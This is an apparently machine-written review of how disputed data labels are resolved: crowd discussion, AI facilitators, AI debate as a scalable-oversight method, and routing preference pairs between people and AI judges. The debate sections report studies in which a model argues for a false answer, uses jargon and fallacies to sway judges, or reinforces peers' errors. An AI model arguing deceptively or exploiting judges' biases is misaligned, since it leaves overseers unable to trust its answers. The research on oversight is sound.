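Groups in which one member wrote much more than another were more likely to agree than groups whose members wrote similar amounts. This surprised Schaekermann and colleagues, since people usually consider balanced participation a sign of good discussion. A talkative worker may have worn the others down, which would be worrying. But the imbalance could also arise because a worker can concede in a few words, such as "You're right, I missed that," or because a worker who knows the relevant rule has more to explain.

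Among the disputes that ended in agreement and had a known answer, balanced groups were also less likely to be right. If forceful workers had been prevailing regardless of the facts, lopsided groups should have been no more accurate than balanced ones, so the result favours the idea that better-informed workers did more of the talking. The evidence is weak, though, because the result barely passed the usual 5% threshold and the researchers used an automatic procedure to choose the model's variables, which makes chance patterns more likely to look significant.

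The researchers also tested whether groups followed the majority. The reported test result implies that either 63 or 73 of the 136 disputes with a 2–1 split ended with everyone on the majority's side. The rest ended with everyone on the minority's side or with no agreement. The researchers took this roughly even division as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with the group. But they counted minority wins and unresolved disputes together. If nearly all of those disputes were unresolved, then almost every group that reached agreement sided with the majority.

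Resisting the majority is also useful only when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with independent errors, the majority was right on 3,840 split votes and wrong on 960. A discussion that reversed 30% of majorities, right and wrong alike, would correct 288 labels and spoil 1,152. To improve on the vote here, discussion must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong majority as a right one. MicroTalk's sentences were unusual because the majority was so often wrong, so a lone dissenter's argument could correct more labels.

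Research on group decisions gives reasons to doubt that discussion usually discriminates this well. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) calls the findings on social influence in human crowds mixed. According to research summarised in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups spend more time on facts that everyone knows than on facts known to one member. People also discount information that contradicts their first preference, and find it more persuasive when someone else confirms it. In a 2–1 split, the dissenter may be the only one who noticed a crucial detail, and would then have nobody to confirm it.

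Workers can also agree more often without exchanging reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled each text. All five agreed on 8% of texts when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the researchers highlighted labels suggested by a language model. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), in which pairs discussed whether tweets were misleading, concludes that open political signals limit the benefit of working together. Invented names like those in the 2018 study can hide a worker's identity, but they can't hide what the worker reveals in comments.

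### The cost of a conversation

Live discussion requires people to be available at the same time. In the 2018 study, 78% of workers completed all four stages, while 13% left after the first. Because of these departures, the researchers excluded 110 of the 418 groups, which had too few members left or had lost their dissenter. Of the remaining 308 groups, 102 had only two active members. Only 206 groups, fewer than half of the original number, held the three-way discussion that the researchers had planned.

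The two-person groups were more likely to reach agreement than the groups of three. The researchers suggest this may be because a third person is difficult to coordinate. This difference also means that dropout affects the measured resolution rate, so a project with better attendance could resolve fewer disputes.

Workers earned $1 for each of four 15-minute stages and another $2 for completing all four. A full session thus cost $6 per worker for ten items, six times the price of the first labels alone, plus a $0.50 bonus for each dispute that ended in agreement. The researchers had offered this bonus for agreeing on the correct answer, but few items had a correct answer on record, so they paid every group that agreed on a label. Workers therefore had a financial reason to agree even if the arguments did not persuade them.

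Cicero avoided the hourly schedule by matching workers while they were online, but someone still had to wait for a partner. A discussion about a sentence took 225 seconds of worker time on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a stored argument and reconsidering. Each participant received $0.50, so a discussion cost $1, as much as 20 reconsideration tasks.

Chen and colleagues recommend saving such methods for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. A developer who needs ordinary training data may do better to buy more labels and accept some errors. Krause and colleagues had likewise reserved discussion for the retinal photographs used to tune and test their model.

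Discussion could be cheaper if workers applied what they learned to later items. After arguing, Cicero's workers scored 73.9% on new sentences, compared with 66.7% for workers who had not argued, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) had five political science students divide citizens' contributions to public consultations into separate arguments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss cases they had labelled very differently. A score for mismatches between their divisions, where lower is better, then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Practice might explain some of the improvement, but one meeting for a whole project costs far less than discussing every dispute.

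### AI partners and facilitators

Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with a language model. Their 133 participants each labelled one product review and one sentence from the 2018 study, then defended both labels in a chat. The model, which was instructed not to use outside knowledge, asked for clarification and pointed out gaps in their reasoning. Participants could then change their labels.

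On sentences with known answers, 64.8% of participants' final labels were right, compared with 48.9% in the 2018 data. Accuracy before discussion had been similar in the two studies. Participants changed 23.9% of their labels on these sentences, compared with 7.6% in 2018, but on sarcasm the two studies did not differ significantly. The 64.8% figure is based on only 71 labels, and the two studies used different people on different platforms, seven years apart. The 2018 figures also include labels that nobody discussed because there was too little disagreement. In MicroTalk, writing down reasons was enough to raise accuracy by seven points, but the newer study had no group that did only this.

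Most of the changed labels on the sentences went from "yes" to "no". A partner that keeps asking for evidence may push people towards "no". This helps when too many of them began with an unsupported "yes", but it could do harm in other cases.

The AI partner did not clearly save labour. Participants spent 15.4 minutes labelling and discussing two items, or 7.7 minutes per item. The 2018 sessions took about an hour of active work for ten items, although part of that hour went on extra items that kept workers busy. The AI did remove the waiting, the dependence on other people and the need for a split vote. Because the model questioned every participant, it could expose errors they shared.

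An AI that drafts a group's conclusion could have more influence over it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements meant to capture a group's common ground on political questions. In its first drafts, the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. When it revised the drafts in response to participants' criticism, it gave minority opinions too much weight.

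Córdova and colleagues gave their AI a narrower role. In their experiment, 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts the others lacked, so the group could find the best candidate only by sharing them. The AI did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too quickly. It wrote to each member privately in some groups and to everyone in others.

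All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with either version of it. This measure combines accuracy with unanimity. Readers can separate the two by using the published odds ratios to work out how many groups were unanimous.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Unanimous | 23 | 37 | 38 |
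| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The AI mainly helped more groups reach agreement, and their agreement was about as reliable as before. That is still an achievement, since the groups that needed help to agree may have been the harder cases. When the AI wrote to everyone, members also mentioned an average of 2.3 of their private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it.

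A labelling project would have to weigh this gain against the loss of a warning, because a facilitator that helps people agree leaves fewer disputes to trigger a review. Suppose an expert reviewed every decision on which a group failed to agree. Without the AI, the expert would review 23 of the 46 decisions, and eight wrong ones would go unreviewed. With the AI writing to everyone, the expert would review only eight decisions, and 12 wrong ones would go unreviewed. The difference between eight and 12 could easily be chance, and raters who all see the same item have fewer private facts to share than these groups did.

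## Debates between AI models as a review stage

Crowd workers in the experiments above mostly defended labels they had chosen themselves. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another model, and may know less than either debater. For the blood-pressure tablets, one model would argue that the four-day plan is safe and the other that it is harmful. The second might quote a leaflet that warns against stopping beta blockers suddenly, and a rater with no medical training could check the quotation. The first might answer that nothing in the exchange shows the user takes a beta blocker.

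### Why a lie should be easy to refute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500, and the judge has no time to count. The debater must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent points to it. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to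 fast calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

The argument holds only if the judge can settle the final step, any evidence the debaters reveal is genuine, and the honest debater knows which half contains the lie. Working out which half could take an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that keep the honest debater's work manageable even when the dishonest one can compute far more.

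The dishonest debater must also commit to one answer in advance. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% without debate to 88.9% with it, but only when the dishonest program had to name its false digit before the debate began. A dishonest program that could change its answer as pixels appeared did much better.

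Irving and colleagues had doubts about human judges because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They also noted that a debate follows one line of argument, while many real questions require weighing several pieces of weak evidence. They wanted debaters to choose their own answers so that nobody had to lie, but most later experiments assign one debater the wrong answer.

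### Judges who could not read the story

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created this gap by giving two models a science-fiction story and hiding it from the judge. The models argued for different answers to a question about the story. The judge saw only their arguments, with software marking which quotations came from the story. In a comparison condition, a single model advised the judge, arguing for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

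| Help the judge received | Human judges right | Model judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several draft arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Persuasive skill helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than the opponent.

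A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, more often than judges who relied on debate, so debate only partly made up for the hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, using models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It beat the judge answering alone when only the debaters could read the article, but not when the judge could read it too. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. A labelling project whose raters can read the whole item should therefore let them read it before setting up a debate.

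### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Raters in labelling projects often already have opinions about what they are judging, a difficulty that experiments with hidden stories leave out. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

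Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them before giving a final answer. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published results also let readers separate the sessions where the adviser was right from those where it was wrong.

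| | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

An adviser who argued for the truth helped judges much more than a debate did. If these rates held for advisers of any quality, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would help more than debate. Kenton and colleagues similarly call the randomly assigned adviser a weak baseline. Debate is better protection when nobody knows whether the adviser is right. In their tests, an adviser that chose its own side convinced judges equally well whether it was right or wrong, but judges could spot a wrong choice much more easily in a debate.

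The advantage of debate over a single adviser depended on judges' prior beliefs. Judges with mainstream views improved by 6.9 points after a debate but got 7.5 points worse with a single adviser. Sceptics improved by 7.0 points after a debate and 5.0 points with an adviser, so the second debater added little for them.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though still not very accurate. The Brier score, which measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with advice from a single model (lower is better). Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, slightly worse than people did after debates but better than they did with a single adviser.

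Among judges with mainstream views, 43% of wrong first answers became right after a debate, and 13% of right ones became wrong. At those rates, debate corrects more answers than it spoils on claims that people misjudge more than a third of the time. In the earlier example with independent errors, however, a discussion helped only if it was more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong majority as a right one. Debate was only about three times as likely, so in that example it would correct about 420 labels and spoil about 510. The rates would surely vary with the type of item, so a project would need to measure them before letting a debate overrule a vote.

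Rahman and colleagues also tried models as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, almost the same as the human judges. When they gave it the background and beliefs of a human participant, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%. Model judges would remove most of the labour cost, but in this test GPT-4o was judging its own arguments.

### Debate as a filter before human review

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, used debate to decide which labels needed human review. The labels recorded whether a passage helped answer a search query. Their system, DREAM, tells one copy of a language model to start from the view that the passage is relevant and another from the view that it is not. Each copy gives a label and its reasons. If the labels match, the system accepts that label. If not, each copy reads the other's argument and tries again. If they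 still disagree after the second round, three crowd workers read the debate and vote.

In a test on 700 passages, DREAM sent 3.5% to people. On the rest, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages, was 95.2%. A single model scored 73.9%. A method that escalated the same share of passages based on the model's confidence scored 82.1%, and had to send half the passages to people to match DREAM. Reading the debate raised the crowd workers' balanced accuracy on the escalated passages from 87.3% to 92.0%. When the researchers labelled 116,622 passages this way, the human work cost about $506.

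The exchange of arguments may not explain most of this gain. When Ban and colleagues stopped after the first round, before either model had read the other's reasoning, and had another model settle the disagreements, balanced accuracy was already 90.0%, compared with 93.3% after two rounds. The single model had wrongly accepted about half the irrelevant passages, and simply asking a copy to start from the opposite view may have corrected much of that bias.

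DREAM still accepted about 8% of irrelevant passages because both models agreed that they were relevant. More rounds of debate did not consistently reduce these false agreements.

Debate worked less well in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), where small models judged whether answers to test questions were correct. The judges were given a reference solution, so they had little to learn from an argument. Debates among three judges lowered accuracy in every configuration, while a vote of three without debate improved on the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

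### The same computing budget spent on votes

A debate produces several answers, so it should be compared with a vote among the same number of answers. Ban and colleagues mainly compared DREAM with single-model methods and crowd workers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with voting on a range of question-answering tests. With one small model, a majority vote raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%, and voting accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had attributed to debate.

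*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate with 23 models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. Debate also required 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), because each model had to reread the others' arguments. *PACE* (2026), which summarises several such comparisons, cites one in which voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings.

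Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that debate among three copies of a model beat a vote using the same amount of compute by about one percentage point for two of the models they tested, and by a smaller, uncertain amount for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when the same models reconsidered alone.

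A project that reviews only disagreements can avoid some of the damage by recording the models' votes before the debate and using those votes to decide which labels to review.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Models often agree because they share errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models from different makers settle factual questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the number of independent votes that n votes are worth:

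n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the models' errors correlate at 0.6, three votes count for about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles may help even less. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 across six datasets. A "skeptic" made more independent errors on some of them.

Debate can remove whatever independence the models' answers had. Batra and colleagues estimate that after repeated debate, three copies of a model counted as roughly one independent vote. They also interrupted models that were about to change their answers. For one model, 65% of the changed answers were already fixed after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a decision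 the model has already made.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to models reinforcing one another's mistakes. In another 17, a model had given the right answer but the final step failed to select it. A better judge might have fixed those failures.

Telling models to value accuracy over agreement made little difference in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). When promised a reward for correct answers, they abandoned right answers about as often as before. Mixing different models is more promising. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. But the benefit is not reliable. Ban and colleagues found that mixed teams labelled passages less accurately because some of the models were weaker, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites work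 in which debate lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

### Persuasive but false arguments

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that better debaters help judges find the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only one side uses rhetorical tricks. In debates about detective stories, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or repeat an early impression. The 369 participants read a debate without seeing the story.

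The rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also did not test debates in which both sides used the same tricks, where the effects might cancel out.

Speaking order mattered more, with participants right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average, about 52%, is hardly better than guessing between two suspects. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time. This may be partly because they answered questions about a story's plot, which a quotation can settle, while a detective puzzle requires weighing clues that both sides can explain. Liu and colleagues had also picked the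 innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed to be the culprit's rival.

A project can reduce the order effect by showing different judges the debate in opposite orders. Asking judges to check the evidence may help too. Participants who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though those who mentioned it may simply have been more careful readers.

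### Questions with no fact to settle

If two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help adults stop taking their medicine, no quotation can show that either is wrong. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, where many disputes reflect conflicting values rather than doubt about facts.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. When told to seek common ground, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies. When they were told to challenge each other, this fell to between 9% and 20%. Yet in every team, the models kept their starting answer in more than 92% of comparisons. A project that escalated items based on how much the models said they agreed would mostly be measuring the effect of its own instructions. A debate could still help whoever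 writes the policy by listing the arguments on each side, but the winning answer should not be used as the label.

### When to call a debate

On this evidence, debate suits factual disputes whose answer lies in material too long or technical for the judge to read, provided the judge can verify quotations from it. For example, raters might disagree about whether a 200-page contract permits a certain payment. Debate is a poor use of money when the judge can read the whole item, when the necessary facts are missing, or when the raters disagree about values.

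A split vote alone cannot identify the items suited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to use three model votes to decide whether to start a debate. The votes helped to find questions on which a debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help. The paper also describes an earlier system, DOWN, which saves computation by starting a debate only when a model's confidence is low.

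*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) describes the closest design for labelling, in which model raters discuss their disagreements to reach a shared label, as human raters often do. In DREAM, models debate every item first, and only the disagreements that remain go to people. No AI developer appears to have published a pipeline for training a language model in which disagreement between raters triggers a debate. The original debate proposal was more ambitious than either labelling system, since it would train the debaters to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists the assumptions needed for such training to make a model safe, including that a model that debates well is also mostly honest. DREAM does not test that assumption, because it only prompts existing models to argue.

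## Choosing human, expert or AI raters for preference data

Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference pairs, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Crowd workers, experts and language models can all do this job, at very different prices. Since 2024, several research teams have built systems that divide the work by estimating where the cheaper rater will go wrong, without first requiring two people to disagree.

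### How a pair trains a chatbot

A developer first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the predicted probability that A is chosen is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and less probable choices cause larger adjustments. A label for A widens the 2-point lead in proportion to 0.12, while a mistaken label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.88, so the wrong label changes the scores about seven times as much as the right one.

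Random mistakes do limited harm as long as correct labels outnumber them on similar pairs. If A is plainly better but 20% of the labels favour B, A's score settles about 1.4 points above B's. When half the labels are wrong, the model can't learn from them which response is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard reward model did no better than chance after researchers flipped 50% of the labels.

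Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If raters keep choosing the longer answer, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning will then produce a long-winded chatbot.

A contested pair can be harmful even when no rater has made a mistake. If five raters split 3–2 in favour of A, training on that pair alone with the majority label would widen A's score lead without limit, while a soft label of 60% would stop the lead at 0.41 points.

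The number of wrong labels in existing datasets is hard to measure. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Cleanlab to look for doubtful labels in public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so it can't separate mistakes from close calls or minority opinions, which probably account for many of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF and SHP.

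### Predicting the value of a mix

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, that plans the labelling of a whole dataset at once. The institute built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs of answers with labels from both crowd workers and GPT-4. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels, using human labels for some pairs and GPT-4's for the rest. They tested the models on RewardBench, where a model must give the better of two answers a higher score.

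They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from counts, such as how many of the human-labelled pairs had long prompts or two similar answers. The squared terms allow for returns that shrink or reverse. For example, the first 500 human labels on long prompts might raise the score, while the next 2,000 add nothing. To divide a dataset, the system simulates many possible assignments, predicts the score of each without training a reward model, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

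On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat all-human labelling on RewardBench. Miranda reports similar patterns on three other datasets. Human labels helped most when the prompt raised moderate safety concerns or made a moderately complex request. This may be because GPT-4 handles simple pairs well enough, while the most complex pairs are at least as hard for crowd workers as for GPT-4. The most complex pairs would be natural candidates for expert review, but the system chooses only between crowd workers and a language model.

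The system's main weakness is that it picks the mix that should score best on RewardBench, and the researchers then judged the result on the same benchmark. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests. A mix chosen this way might therefore produce a reward model that is no better in use.

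### Finding labels the AI probably got wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for errors in individual labels. Their method is meant partly for companies where only in-house specialists may read the data, which makes each human label expensive. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose and subtract its score for the one GPT-4o rejected.

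A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A gap near or below zero means the reward model could not fit the label even after training on it, so the label may be wrong. The method keeps labels with large positive gaps and automatically reverses those with the most negative gaps. People review pairs starting just above the cut-off for reversal and work upwards.

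The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps, leaving out the doubtful ones. After a few rounds on a random sample of a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. People label about a quarter of the sample, or 6–7% of the full dataset.

The researchers used two datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts. The reward model's agreement with human labels on a separate test set rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. Relabelling each full dataset and training on it raised agreement to 91.8% and 89.6%, respectively. The researchers also trained chatbots on the resulting pairs and measured how often the chatbots' answers beat the starting model's.

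| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues think their method beat all-human labelling because it left out noisy labels. That is plausible, but the final reward model also relabelled every pair, which would smooth out individual raters' quirks. A reward model trained on all the human labels could do the same and would be a fairer comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, judged which answers won, so the table doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

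In a test with five rounds of human labels on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers gave human labels no extra weight and stopped filtering out doubtful AI labels, so choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. A few thousand corrections have little effect if a much larger number of wrong labels remain in the training set.

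The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o and the reward model share. If GPT-4o consistently prefers confident medical advice, the reward model learns the same preference, so the gaps are large and no person sees the pairs. The only protection is a check on fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the high-gap group. The automatic reversals can also change correct labels, because a label that contradicts the general pattern may be a valid exception and nobody reads the pair before the method reverses it.

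Liu, Zeng and colleagues look for pairs similar to those a reward model is known to get wrong, which makes confident mistakes easier to find. People carefully verify a set of pairs, and the researchers test the reward model on them. For every pair it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar unverified pairs. They retrieve fewer for pairs it gets right, such as four when its confidence is 60% and one when it is 90%. A group of language models then labels the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage then expanded the set to 26 million. The largest reward model trained on them beat every earlier open model on all seven tests.

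### A slower judge for unfamiliar pairs

A chatbot's answers change during reinforcement learning, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike its training data. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send such cases to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than their small reward model but too slow to judge every pair.

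Their trigger is a measure of unfamiliarity:

u = √(1 + λd)

Here d grows as a pair's internal features move away from those of the training pairs, and λ is a constant that sets the scale. A familiar pair has a value of u close to 1. A reward model can also be unsure because two answers are about equally good. Their scores are then close, but u can stay low. The system doesn't send such pairs to the stronger judge, because a second judgment would probably add little. If DeepSeek-R1 rates a pair it receives as a tie, the system sets the score difference to zero.

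The researchers tried several thresholds on RewardBench and compared each with sending the same number of random pairs.

| Threshold for u | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, unfamiliar pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
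| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

At the lowest threshold, the system got 86% of the possible improvement in a little over half the time. Unfamiliar pairs took the judge longer than random ones, but for the same total time, about 540 seconds, the method still reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random selection. On RM-Bench, a harder test, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when 44% of the pairs went to the judge, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%.

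Safety questions on RewardBench were an exception, with random selection working better than selecting unfamiliar pairs. Sending 42.5% of all pairs raised accuracy on these questions from 89.4% to 91.6% when the system chose at random, but only to 90.0% when it chose unfamiliar pairs. The reward model probably made some of its safety mistakes on pairs that looked familiar, which selecting unfamiliar pairs would miss.

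Sending pairs to the judge had a small effect on the finished chatbot. With no judge, the chatbot won 28.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard test. This rose to 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs went to the judge during training, and to 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs did. Differences this small could easily change if the researchers repeated the training.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Most of these thresholds come from trial and error. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead lets a project choose how often an AI judge must agree with people, then calculates the threshold that achieves this.

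The method needs a confidence score for each judgment. To get one, the researchers prompt the judge several times, each time with example preferences from a different person, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. If these simulated raters disagree, confidence is low.

The project then tests the judge on a small set of pairs with human labels, about 500 in the main experiments. It starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that allows for sampling error. It stops before this limit exceeds the target.

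Suppose the target is 90% agreement, and the project accepts a 10% risk of missing it. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 8.8%, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 27, or 9%. The upper limit is then 11.5%, so the project has to keep a stricter threshold.

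Allowing for luck helps the full method meet its target. On TL;DR, with a 90% target, the full method succeeded in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, compared with only 47.5% when setting GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate alone.

To save money, Jung and colleagues try a small model first, then a larger one, and use GPT-4 only if neither is confident enough. On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 80% agreement, this cascade reached 80.2% on the 77.6% of pairs it accepted, at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. Raising the target to 85% reduced the share of pairs accepted to 60.9% with one simulated rater. Using five simulated raters increased that share only to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

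People disagreed more about the pairs the system skipped. On average, 82% of raters sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. A single person would therefore often give a skipped pair a label that most people reject, so the project should ask several people.

The guarantee applies only if the test pairs resemble the ones the judge will see later, though it held when the researchers used answers from different chatbots. It is also an average, so a judge could disagree with people on half the medical pairs and still meet a 90% target if medical pairs were only 5% of those it accepted. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a newer method with a similar guarantee. The method corrects for bias in how a judge chooses between two answers and can accept more judgments at the same error rate.

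### Human and AI fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind split a task with factual answers between people and AI. They used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot, and high-quality human raters had already marked each one accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one.

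The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of crowd workers was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers used human votes only where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%. People were right on 71.3% of these 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. At the average rating speed, people would need about 60 hours to rate them, compared with the roughly 420 hours it took to rate every sentence. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences.

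Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the crowd workers saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they accepted more of its mistakes. In a later round, after the workers had gained experience, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. A project would need to repeat such tests as its raters improve.

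### Measures of success

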